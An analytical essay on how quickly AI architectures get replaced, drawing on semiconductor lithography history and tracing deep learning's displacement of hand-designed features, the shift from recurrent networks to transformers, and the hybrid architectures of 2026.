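The machines that used 248-nanometre ultraviolet light had both problems. They went on sale in 1988 and took eleven years to overtake the previous generation, which used 365-nanometre light. The existing resists did not work with the new light, and chemists needed several years to develop one that did. Meanwhile, a new kind of mask allowed the old machines to print features of 350 nanometres instead of 500, a reduction of 30 per cent. With the same lens, mask and resist, the smallest printable feature is proportional to the wavelength, so moving from 365 to 248 nanometres would shrink it by about 32 per cent,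 only slightly more than the new mask did on the old machines.

In the two cases at the lower left of the table, by contrast, the old machines survived because their challengers, which used electron beams and X-rays, lacked suitable complements. A third challenger, which could use existing masks and resists, then quickly replaced the old machines. Adner and Kapoor call this pattern an illusion of resilience. An established method may last a long time only because none of its rivals is ready for use.

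All ten cases fit the framework, but they come from one industry, and the second factor, the old technology's room for improvement, is hard to separate from the outcome. Adner and Kapoor judged it by how much the old technology actually improved, and a technology that stays on sale longer has more time to improve. The industry also moved research effort to the 248-nanometre machines when their successors ran late, so the delay itself caused some of the old technology's improvement. The evidence about complements is stronger, because the history of the resist shows what held the new machines back. In the displacement condition, b should therefore be the newcomer's quality in actual use, which may be far below its quality in a laboratory, and a should include any improvement the incumbent's developers can still make.

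### Three tests for AI

The first test is how much better a new architecture or training method is than the best version of the old one available at the same date, in the conditions in which people would use them. A comparison with the old method from some years earlier would also count progress that both could share. If the newcomer wins only in small experiments, or only after someone has written special software for it, its advantage in use is smaller than its published results suggest.

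Compatibility also matters. Adopting a new option while keeping the old one is not turnover, and even replacing the old one is weak evidence about lock-in if the new one works with people's existing tools, data and skills. The best evidence comes from cases where people switched from an established option to an incompatible one with advantages that the established option's developers could not copy.

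The third test is who must switch together. Farmers can replace chemical pesticides with predatory insects only if their neighbours do the same, since spray drifting from the next field kills the insects. Railways had a similar problem with track gauges. North America had six in widespread use by the 1870s, but according to Puffert it soon settled on one, because some railways joined to form larger systems and independent companies cooperated. Spain still has its own gauge because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion. In AI, the number of people who have to agree varies greatly between layers. A company can change how it trains its next model without asking anyone outside, but a new kind of chip is of little use until others write software for it.

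## Deep learning's displacement of hand-designed features, 2012 to 2018

Between 2012 and 2018, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) replaced the leading methods for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text. This change is probably the best evidence for premise 2, that researchers replace AI's architectures and training methods quickly. The older methods had been developed over decades, but deep learning replaced them as the leading methods within a few years of first clearly outperforming them.

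### Feature engineering

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. A small movement of the camera changes almost all of these numbers, so a simple learning program can learn little from the raw grid. Researchers therefore used to write code that turned the grid into more useful measurements, called features, and then train a simple classifier on those. Designing the features was called feature engineering.

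*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) presents HOG, a typical set of hand-designed features for finding people in pictures. The program measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, and in which direction. It divides the picture into small cells and totals the changes in each cell under nine directions, giving sharper changes more weight. It then groups the cells into larger blocks, evens out the contrast in each block and passes the totals to a classifier, which decides whether they show a person. Only the classifier learns from examples. Dalal and Triggs designed the earlier steps themselves and chose the number of directions. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) presents SIFT, another widely used set of features, which describes small patches of an image in a way that stays the same when an object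 appears larger or rotated.

A deep network doesn't need such a stage because it takes in the pixels directly. Training adjusts the weights in all its layers together, so the early layers come to compute whatever measurements reduce the errors in its output. People still choose the architecture and the training data, but they no longer specify the features.

### Images

From 2010 an annual contest, the ImageNet challenge, let researchers compare methods directly. Every team trained on the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored all the programs on the same test images (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A program could offer five labels for each image and made an error if none was right.

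The winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features and had error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 per cent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a deep network with 60 million weights, now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, gives its error rate as 16.4 per cent. A version trained on extra images had an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, so AlexNet made 37 per cent fewer errors even without the extra images. The Tokyo entry was also no better than the previous year's winner, which suggests that progress with hand-designed features had slowed.

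Other researchers switched to deep networks almost at once. The vast majority of entries used them in 2013, and almost all teams did in 2014. The winning error rate fell to 11.7 per cent in 2013, 6.7 per cent in 2014 and 2.25 per cent in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person gets about 5 per cent of the images wrong.

Hand-designed features lasted slightly longer in object detection, where a program must find every object in a picture and mark its position. A University of Amsterdam team won this part of the contest in 2013 with hand-designed descriptions of colour, and used a deep network only to adjust the scores.

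### Speech

Speech recognition programs had several hand-designed stages. The first stage cut the sound into short frames and reduced each one to a few numbers, usually cepstral coefficients, which summarise the frame's mix of frequencies and leave out detail that experts considered irrelevant to the words. A Gaussian mixture model, a sum of bell curves fitted to recorded speech, then estimated how well each frame matched each of several thousand fragments of speech sounds. A hidden Markov model accounted for differences in the timing of speech, and a language model gave higher scores to likely sequences of words.

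Researchers at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM replaced the Gaussian mixture model with a deep network that took several neighbouring frames as input. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) collected their results in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. The table gives the share of words each system got wrong, or the share of sentences for Bing.

| Task | Mixture model | Deep network | Reduction in errors |
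|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google Voice Input | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The comparison is fair to the older method, because the mixture models were highly tuned and the one for Google Voice Input was trained on far more data than the network. On Switchboard, a mixture model needed 2,000 hours of recordings to reach an error rate of 18.6 per cent, which the network matched with 309 hours. The gains on YouTube and broadcast news were much smaller and might not have persuaded anyone on their own.

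The network replaced only one stage of the system, leaving the hidden Markov model and the language model in place. The old system also labelled each frame of the network's training data with the fragment of sound it belonged to. But the change weakened the case for cepstral coefficients, which engineers had favoured partly because a mixture model works best when its inputs are roughly independent of one another. A deep network doesn't need independent inputs. On TIMIT, a small test of speech recognition, networks did better with less processed measurements of frequency, which cut their error rate from 22.4 to 20.7 per cent.

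### Translation

For decades the dominant approach to machine translation was statistical, and usually phrase-based. A program used large collections of translated text to build a phrase table, which listed short sequences of words with their possible translations and the probability of each. It then assembled a sentence from these phrases, using a separate language model to score how well the result read.

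In 2016 Google built a translation system that used a single neural network for the whole task. It had two recurrent parts, which process a sequence one step at a time. One read the original sentence, the other wrote the translation, and developers trained them together. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) compared it with phrase-based systems on public tests using BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The network scored 38.95 against 37.0 from English to French, and 24.61 against 20.7 from English to German.

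BLEU is only a rough guide to quality. A further stage of training raised the English–French score by almost a point, yet readers rated the translations no higher. To compare the network with Google's own phrase-based service, Wu and colleagues therefore had bilingual raters score 500 sentences in each of six language directions from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the network 4.26 and human translators 4.64. Wu and colleagues describe this as a 60 per cent reduction in errors, but the figure is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the network closed. That share ranged from 58 to 87 per cent across the six directions.

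Other comparisons also showed a large improvement. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) counted 54 per cent fewer mistakes in a neural system's translations than in a purely phrase-based system's. It also cites the 2016 round of WMT, an annual translation contest, in which neural systems did significantly better than phrase-based ones in eight of the nine language directions they entered.

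Shortly before, a neural system had scored only 16.5 on English-to-German translation, while a phrase-based system scored 20.7. Neural systems were slow, translated rare words badly and sometimes left out part of a sentence. Google's engineers reduced these problems by splitting rare words into pieces, using less precise arithmetic and running the network on custom chips. In Adner and Kapoor's terms, neural translation had needed complements before it could compete.

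### The end of task-specific language systems

Unlike most language tasks, translation had one large market and plenty of training data. For other tasks, such as answering questions or finding company names in a text, researchers often built a pipeline of programs. One labelled each word's part of speech, another worked out the grammar of the sentence, and others identified names, established who did what to whom, and matched pronouns to the people they referred to. Each program's output became the next one's input, and the final stage was specific to the task.

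*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) showed that one network could take over many of these tasks. Google pre-trained BERT, a transformer, on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia by hiding some of the words and training the network to predict them. To adapt it to a task, a researcher adds a single output layer and briefly trains the whole network on examples of that task. BERT beat the previous best results on eleven tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, it scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT, another pre-trained transformer.

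Comparing BERT with the systems that came before GPT gives better evidence of the end of the old approach. With one faulty test excluded, BERT averaged 82.1 on GLUE, while the best pre-GPT results on each test averaged 74.0. The gain varied widely between tests. Scores rose from 35.0 to 60.5 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, but only from 93.2 to 94.9 for judging whether film reviews are favourable. Many of the systems that BERT beat were already neural networks, so by 2018 the main change was that researchers no longer had to design a separate system for each task.

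The old linguistic categories remained useful for describing what BERT had learned. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) kept BERT's weights fixed and trained small classifiers to predict linguistic labels from the numbers inside each layer. Information about parts of speech appeared in the earliest layers, followed by grammatical structure, the roles of the people and things in a sentence, and finally the links between different mentions of the same thing. This is roughly the order of the hand-built pipeline, but BERT can also revise an earlier step. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto", classifiers for the early layers labelled Toronto a city. Classifiers for later layers, which also identified Toronto as the one being "smoked", labelled it a team. Tenney and colleagues caution that finding such information in a network does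 not show how the network uses it.

### Why researchers could switch so quickly

The new methods easily pass the first of the three tests set out earlier, which compares a new method with the best version of the old one available at the same date. They won by wide margins in laboratory experiments, on real voice queries and against Google's working translation service. Shared benchmarks made the margins public, and after the 2012 results image researchers could have little doubt about which method worked better.

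Neural networks were compatible with most of what researchers had already accumulated. The most expensive parts were labelled photographs, transcribed recordings and translated texts, and all of these worked just as well for training them. Google Translate's users typed in their sentences as before. The benefit of the installed base in the displacement condition was therefore small, but the code for computing features and the knowledge of how to tune it lost their value. The episode shows that researchers will give up that kind of investment for a large gain, but it is much weaker evidence about cases where a switch would also make the data useless.

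Hardly anyone had to coordinate with others to adopt deep learning. A laboratory could enter a deep network in the ImageNet challenge whatever its competitors did, and Google could change its translation system without asking other companies. BERT made switching even easier because Google published the code and the trained weights. With those, a researcher could reproduce any result in the paper in at most an hour on a single cloud machine rented from Google.

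### Decades of neglect

The turnover looks much less rapid when measured from an earlier date. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) points out that most of the ingredients of deep learning had existed for decades. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust the weights in every layer, more than once since the 1960s. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, the type of network AlexNet is. Hooker attributes much of the delay to a lack of suitable chips.

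In speech recognition, neural networks spent about two decades as an addition to mixture models, the method they later replaced. Hinton and colleagues recall that researchers had some success around 1990 with networks that had a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). The improvement was too small for the networks to replace mixture models, so engineers mainly used them to supply those models with extra features.

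The long use of mixture models was not necessarily lock-in. If neural networks were no better on the machines of the time, researchers lost nothing immediate by staying with mixture models, though few people could see how good the networks would become with larger machines and more data. This may be another case of Adner and Kapoor's illusion of resilience, in which the old method lasted because neural networks weren't ready. A supporter of the turnover argument can fairly reply that researchers dropped the old methods quickly once the networks were ready. But for anyone worried about early choices, a delay of twenty years or more matters even if the change itself takes only two.

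### Where the old methods survived

Older methods stayed in use for years after deep learning began winning contests. Google was still running a phrase-based translation service in 2016, four years after AlexNet, and *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* described the phrase-based approach as the mainstream one in 2017. In grammatical error correction, a more specialised field, phrase-based methods were setting records while neural ones took over translation. *Phrase-based Machine Translation is State-of-the-Art for Automatic Grammatical Error Correction* (2016) found that a basic phrase-based system, properly tuned for the task, beat the best published results on a standard test by a significant margin. The paper nonetheless predicted that neural methods would reach grammatical error correction too.

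Old methods could also still be useful when combined with new ones. When Google's engineers combined their speech network with the mixture model it was meant to replace, the error rate fell from 12.2 to 11.8 per cent. This small gain was a weak reason to maintain two systems for long, but it may have given companies a reason to delay switching off the old one.

Hand-designed components did not disappear from AI for good, either. Schiestle and Imbrie's *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (2025) describes how developers now build new ones around trained models, such as a search tool that finds relevant documents and adds them to a user's question. A later model sometimes learns to do the same job without them. The Go-playing program AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a single network for both. The shift from hand-designed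 to learned parts therefore recurs, and the one from 2012 to 2018 was unusually large.

### Skills and careers

Some of the leading specialists in hand-designed features retrained themselves within two years. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman belonged to an Oxford team that entered the 2012 ImageNet challenge with SIFT features and had an error rate of 27.0 per cent. In 2014 the two of them entered a deep network that came second, with an error rate of 7.3 per cent. They had a strong incentive to change, and much of what they knew about running experiments on images was presumably still useful. Users' skills were the hardest thing to replace in the case of the QWERTY keyboard, but typists who change keyboards have less to gain than these researchers did and can reuse less of what they know.

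Newcomers mattered at least as much. The challenge attracted 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and most came from laboratories that had not entered before. These laboratories had less invested in the old features, so the field's rapid growth weakened its inertia, as Farrell and Klemperer's analysis would predict. Xerox's European research centre, which had won in 2011 with hand-designed features, entered again in 2012 but does not appear among the teams of 2013 or 2014.

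## From recurrent networks to transformers

The neural networks that replaced phrase-based translation in 2016 were recurrent, and within about two years most machine translation research teams had moved to the transformer. This is the clearest case for premise 2, because one neural architecture displaced another that was itself new and successful.

### How an LSTM processes a sentence

The main kind of recurrent network is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997. A first stage turns each token in a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), and the LSTM then processes these vectors one at a time. It carries two vectors of fixed size from each step to the next, a memory c and an output h.

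At step t, the LSTM combines the new token's vector with the previous output and computes four more vectors. One is a candidate g, the possible new contents of the memory. The other three are gates, f, i and o, whose entries all lie between 0 and 1. The LSTM then updates its memory and output, entry by entry:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

h(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

The forget gate f controls how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i controls how much of the candidate g enters, and the output gate o controls how much of the memory reaches the output. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If one entry of the memory is 0.8 and the next token produces f = 0.9, i = 0.5 and g = −0.2, the new entry is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.62. If f stays close to 1 and i close to 0, the entry hardly changes for many steps, so the LSTM can retain whether a subject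 is plural until the verb arrives.

The gates at step t depend on h(t−1), which depends on h(t−2), and so on back to the first token. A sentence of 50 tokens therefore takes 50 steps in order, however many processors are available. Training also has to work back through the same steps to calculate how to adjust the weights. A GPU can process many sentences at once, but long sentences take more memory, so fewer fit.

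### How attention works

Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks. As Popescu-Belis (2019) recounts in *Context in Neural Machine Translation*, the first recurrent translators encoded a whole sentence as one vector and did badly on long sentences. In 2014 researchers added a mechanism that let the decoder, the part that writes the translation, use the encoder's output for every word of the original. Google's 2016 system had eight recurrent (LSTM) layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, connected by attention. The transformer kept attention but had no recurrent layers.

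A transformer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query represents the information relevant to the token, the key represents what the token can be matched on, and the value is the information it passes on. To update a token, the network compares its query with every token's key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values.

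In this example, the word "sleeps" in "the dog sleeps" has the query (1, 2, 0, 1). The numbers are invented, and each value is a single number to keep the sum short.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| dog | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 10 |
| sleeps | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 4 |

The third column holds dot products, which are found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The next column shows each dot product divided by the square root of the key's length. Without this step, long vectors would give very large scores, nearly all the weight would fall on one token, and training would slow down. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which here gives 1/11.1, 7.39/11.1 and 2.72/11.1. The new number for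 "sleeps" is 0.09 × 1 + 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 4, or about 7.7, most of which comes from "dog".

"The" and "dog" go through the same calculation with their own queries, and neither has to wait for the result for "sleeps". With all the queries stacked in a grid Q, the keys in K and the values in V, one formula covers the whole sentence:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here d is the length of a key and Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. The formula is mainly two multiplications of large grids of numbers, which GPUs do very fast. A transformer still computes its layers in order, but the original one had only six in each part, however long the sentence. Each attention layer had eight sets of queries, keys and values. Because attention by itself ignores word order, the model also added a pattern of numbers to each token's vector to mark the token's position.

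For n tokens and vectors of length d, an attention layer needs roughly n²d calculations and a recurrent layer needs roughly nd². With vectors of 512 numbers, attention needs about a tenth as many calculations as recurrence for 50 tokens, but about ten times as many for 5,000. The extra computation on long sequences later gave researchers a reason to return to recurrent designs.

The parallelism also helps much more in training than in use. During training the correct translation is available, so the network can work on every position at once, with later words hidden from earlier positions. When it translates a new sentence, it must still produce tokens one at a time.

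### The results of 2017

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) tested two sizes of transformer on standard translation data. The table compares them with Google's recurrent system and with ConvS2S, a convolutional network Facebook had published just a month earlier. Computation is measured in arithmetic operations.

| System | English–German BLEU | Computation | English–French BLEU | Computation |
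|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On English–German, the small transformer beat Google's system with a seventh of the computation. On English–French, it scored lower than Google's system, but the large transformer scored higher with a sixth of the computation. One passage of the paper gives the large model's English–French score as 41.0, which would still be a record for a single model. Training the large transformer took three and a half days on eight GPUs, whereas Google's largest system had taken six days on 96 older GPUs.

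Vaswani and colleagues estimated the computation figures by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and the speed of each. The figures therefore measure the chip capacity a training run tied up, including any that stood idle, so an architecture that keeps its chips busy does better. This is a reasonable way to count, since a laboratory pays for idle chips too.

A comparison with Google's 2016 system still overstates the advantage of the transformer's architecture, because the transformer also used newer training techniques. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) separated the two effects by adding the newer techniques to an LSTM translator. These included several sets of attention weights instead of one, a way of keeping the numbers inside each layer in a stable range, and a better training schedule. Under the same conditions, the improved recurrent network scored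 41.0 on English–French and the large transformer scored 40.7. On English–German, they scored 28.5 and 27.9.

Less than a year after the transformer appeared, recurrent networks that included some of its improvements had caught up with it in quality. Incumbent technologies can often catch up this way. But the recurrent network still took more compute to train. On English–French, both networks trained for about five days, but the recurrent one used 32 GPUs and the transformer 16.

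### The takeover in research and in products

Researchers switched to the transformer anyway. It appeared in June 2017, and by the 2018 news translation task at WMT, an annual contest, at least 23 of the 35 teams used it in some form. This count is based on the team-by-team descriptions in *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2018). Popescu-Belis exaggerates slightly in writing that virtually all systems used it. The University of Edinburgh, whose recurrent system had the highest BLEU score for English to German in 2017, still used only recurrent networks for most of its language pairs. LMU Munich entered much the same kind of recurrent system as the year before.

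Microsoft's entry shows that the change could take little work. Junczys-Dowmunt (2018), in *Microsoft's Submission to the WMT2018 News Translation Task*, reproduced Edinburgh's 2017 system and then replaced the recurrent network with transformers, using the same training data and nearly the same procedure. On the 2017 test, a single recurrent network scored 27.7, a small transformer 28.8 and a large one 30.0. Microsoft's final system ranked first in English–German by BLEU, although Junczys-Dowmunt credits this mostly to better filtering of the training data.

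Products changed more unevenly. ModernMT, a commercial translation service, was running on a transformer by July 2018, but Google kept recurrent networks in some products for longer. One was Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in Gmail. It had to respond within 60 milliseconds for 90% of requests. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, found that transformers predicted the text of e-mails better than LSTMs of similar size, but judged the LSTM better for the product because it ran faster. The LSTM also trained faster. On the same number of GPUs, an LSTM with 80 million weights took 74 hours and a transformer with 84 million took 202. Transformers therefore did not always train faster, and their training speed may matter less for short texts such as e-mails.

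Google Translate went through an intermediate stage. In June 2020, Caswell and Liang (2020) announced in *Recent Advances in Google Translate* that Google had replaced its 2016 system with a transformer encoder and a recurrent decoder. In earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues, this combination scored 41.1 on English–French, compared with 39.9 for a recurrent encoder with a transformer decoder. Most of the transformer's benefit seemed to come from the encoder, and the recurrent decoder was much faster in use.

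Recurrent decoders are faster than transformer decoders because they only update a memory of fixed size for each new token, while transformer decoders must compare the token with all those before it. *Accelerating Transformer Decoding via a Hybrid of Self-attention and Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) reports that hybrids with recurrent decoders translated 2.8 to 4.1 times as fast as full transformers with comparable quality. The hybrids were faster partly because they had one decoder layer instead of four or six.

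If a takeover is complete when the old option goes out of use, transformers took over in most research teams in a little over a year, but after three years Google still used a recurrent network for half the work of translation. That is fast by the standards of keyboards and railways, and quicker than the previous change in Google Translate, which had used phrase-based methods for about a decade.

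### An advantage that grows with computation

If a well-tuned recurrent network could match the transformer in 2018, the recurrent design must have lost so completely for other reasons. One is that transformers were cheaper to train, but scale was probably the larger reason. The best measurement comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same collection of web pages, tuning the size of the training steps separately for each architecture. They compared how much computation each needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

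No model can bring the loss down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues put the floor at 1.9 and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of computation C:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

The exponent α, which researchers call the scaling slope, determines how fast the loss above the floor shrinks as computation grows. The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

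| Network | Exponent α | Reduction in loss above the floor from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% |
| Early transformer | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% |

Because the slopes differ, the transformer's advantage depends on scale. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less computation a new method needs to match the old one. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times less to reach the harder target of 2.5. Extending the curves to the amounts of computation developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

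An installed base gives little protection against a rival of this kind. Suppose that years of tuned code and experience with LSTMs had cut the computation they needed tenfold. A laboratory aiming for the easier target would then have done slightly better to stay with the LSTM, since switching offered only a 7.9-fold gain. A laboratory aiming for the harder one would have saved almost two-thirds of its computation by switching. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, as training budgets grow, the gain over an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year without any new invention. At that rate, starting from a 77-fold gain in 2017, even experience that cut computation a thousandfold would have protected the LSTM for only about five years. This assumes that the experience did not itself become more valuable as models grew.

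The same property can protect an incumbent in another way. A method that pulls ahead only at large scale looks unremarkable in a small experiment, and may even look worse. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, researchers may then not identify it until someone commits a great deal of computation. The transformer avoided this problem because it already did well on translation with a modest amount of computation.

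These measurements have serious limits. The models were tiny even by the standards of 2017, when the large transformer had 213 million weights, and they processed only 128 tokens at a time. The figure of 77 is extrapolated well beyond the range of the experiments, although two earlier estimates that Gundlach and colleagues cite, of 60 times and of 20 to 50 times, are broadly similar. Small errors in the slopes also become large when extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the advances they considered gave a gain of 3,360 times at 2023 levels of computation. When they made the gap between the two slopes a quarter smaller or larger, holding the results at the bottom of their measured range fixed, that estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

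The size of the transformer's advantage also depends on which recurrent network it is compared with. The LSTM in these experiments had a single layer and no attention, while the recurrent translation systems of 2016 to 2018 had many layers and relied on attention. Gundlach and colleagues used one layer because adding a second made the results worse at the sizes they tried. They also concede that better tuning might improve the LSTM's slope, because few people have studied how LSTMs scale. The experiment therefore shows the transformer's gain over a plain LSTM. Its gain over the best recurrent network of 2018 was probably smaller, but these curves don't show by how much.

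### One large replacement, then refinement

Gundlach and colleagues also tested the changes made inside the transformer since 2017. They took a modern version and put back four older components: the function applied inside each layer, the method of keeping numbers in a stable range, the way of marking positions, and the schedule for training step sizes. Multiplying the gains from each modern replacement measured separately suggested a total gain of 3.55 times, but together the replacements gave only 1.33 times and left the slope almost unchanged. Even with the step from the LSTM included, the total gain from everything they tested was 7.9 times at the easier target.

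The gains are more concentrated at 2023 levels of computation. By their extrapolation, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale so that multiplicative gains can be added. Most of the rest comes from a better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of training data.

This suggests one large replacement followed by years of refinement. Transformers appear to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, because developers train larger ones, but comparing the same models with another transformer of the same type shows no improvement in method. A steep curve of "algorithmic progress" is therefore poor evidence that researchers keep replacing their methods.

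The finding covers only part of the field, however. Gundlach and colleagues included innovations only up to 2023 and looked only at the efficiency of pre-training. They did not run their own experiments on better training data, or on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. For mixture-of-experts models, they relied on other studies, which estimated a gain of about twofold.

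### What researchers had to give up

The transformer does worst on the first of the three tests, the comparison with the best version of the old method. In 2018 it took less compute to train for translation than the best recurrent networks, but its translations were only about as good and it was slower to run. Its larger advantage came with scale, and most researchers switched before they could have measured it. Some may have switched because of published record results, or because other researchers were switching.

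The transformer replaced recurrent networks quickly largely because it was compatible with existing data, tools and methods. Like recurrent networks, it took sentences split into tokens and produced a probability for each possible next token. Vaswani and colleagues trained it on public collections of translated sentences that recurrent networks had already used, and split the French data with the same vocabulary method as Google's 2016 system. They ran it on ordinary GPUs and set its weights with the usual training algorithm, both of which have outlasted several architectures. Its division into an encoder and a decoder also came from its predecessors. The switching cost c and the lost benefit of the installed base, r·n, were therefore both small in the displacement condition.

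Like the switch to deep learning, the move from recurrent networks to transformers is therefore weak evidence about how quickly researchers would adopt an architecture that needed different chips, data or training methods.

Teams could also switch to transformers without waiting for others to do so. Vaswani and colleagues published their code, and by early 2019 most of the free software packages for neural translation included a transformer, so a team could change architecture and keep the package it knew. It lost its tuned recurrent code and its trained models, whose weights were useless in the new network, but teams already trained new models for each year's contest.

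## Has the transformer been replaced since 2017?

In 2022 the computer scientist Sasha Rush reviewed five years of changes to transformers and concluded that nothing important in the core design had changed. He told Potts (2022) that code from 2017 still looked much like current code. That is no longer true, because developers have since altered most of the transformer's main parts, and many new models contain recurrent layers again. But the leading open-weight models all still use attention.

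### Changes inside the architecture

Most of the changes reduce the computation or memory needed to process long texts. With standard attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. While it writes, the model must also store the keys and values for all the text so far. For a model with 70 billion weights and a text of a million tokens, this takes about 320 gigabytes, according to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*.

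The table describes the main changes. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, is the source for all of them except mixture of experts.

| Change | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared or compressed attention memory | Several queries share one set of keys and values, or the model stores a shortened version of them | Kimi K2 |
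| Sparse attention | Each token looks at only some of the earlier tokens, such as the nearest ones or those that a small scoring layer picks | GLM-5.3 |
| Mixture of experts | The model has many small networks for processing a token and uses only a few of them each time | MiniMax-M2 |
| Linear attention | The model adds each token's information to a memory of fixed size | Qwen3.8 |
| State space layer | The model also keeps a fixed-size memory, but updates it by rules taken from the mathematics of changing systems | Nemotron 3 |

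Mixture of experts keeps the attention layers and changes the layers between them, which process each token separately. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model that has 256 experts in each of the changed layers and uses eight of them for each token. As a result, it uses only 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion weights per token.

The sentence "the dog sleeps", used earlier to illustrate attention, also shows how linear attention saves memory. The layer multiplies each word's key by its value and adds up the results:

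1 × (0, 0, 1, 0) + 10 × (1, 1, 0, 1) + 4 × (0, 1, 0, 0) = (10, 14, 1, 10)

The dot product of this memory with the query for "sleeps", (1, 2, 0, 1), is 48. Dividing by 6, the total of the query's matches with the three keys, gives 8, close to the 7.7 that ordinary attention produced. A longer text would change the four numbers in the memory but not add a fifth. But the layer can no longer look up one word separately. The 14, for example, is the sum of 10 from "dog" and 4 from "sleeps".

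Linear attention and state space layers are recurrent, like the LSTM, but their updates are simpler. In Mamba, a well-known state space design, the controls on the memory depend on the current token and not on the previous output, so a computer can combine many steps in parallel during training. This avoids the LSTM's main disadvantage compared with the transformer.

### How common hybrids have become

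Tan and colleagues listed 59 model releases from 14 families, and 58 of those releases had enough published detail about their architecture to classify. They call a model a hybrid if it combines two or more ways of handling context. The last column below shows how many hybrids in their list have linear attention or state space layers.

| Period | Releases | Hybrids | Hybrids with recurrent layers |
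|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024–25 | 25 | 9 (36%) | 6 (24%) |
| 2026, to 22 September | 27 | 17 (63%) | 9 (33%) |

The rise in hybrids overstates the return of recurrence, because the label also covers models that combine two kinds of attention. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, every layer uses attention, but five of every six layers look only at nearby tokens and the sixth looks at all tokens.

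Tan and colleagues chose the releases by judgement and did not weight them by use. Six of the 17 hybrids from 2026 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Still, nine of the twelve families with a release that year included at least one hybrid, so the trend doesn't depend on Qwen. More seriously, the list has no GPT, Claude or Gemini model, because the companies that sell closed models mostly keep their architectures secret. Hybrids could be more or less common among the most capable models of 2026 than among the open ones.

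The survey also examines eleven open-weight models that were near the top of the testing company Artificial Analysis's index on 22 September 2026. Five of them, including the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3, have recurrent layers, usually three for every attention layer. But all eleven keep some layers that give a token direct access to individual earlier tokens.

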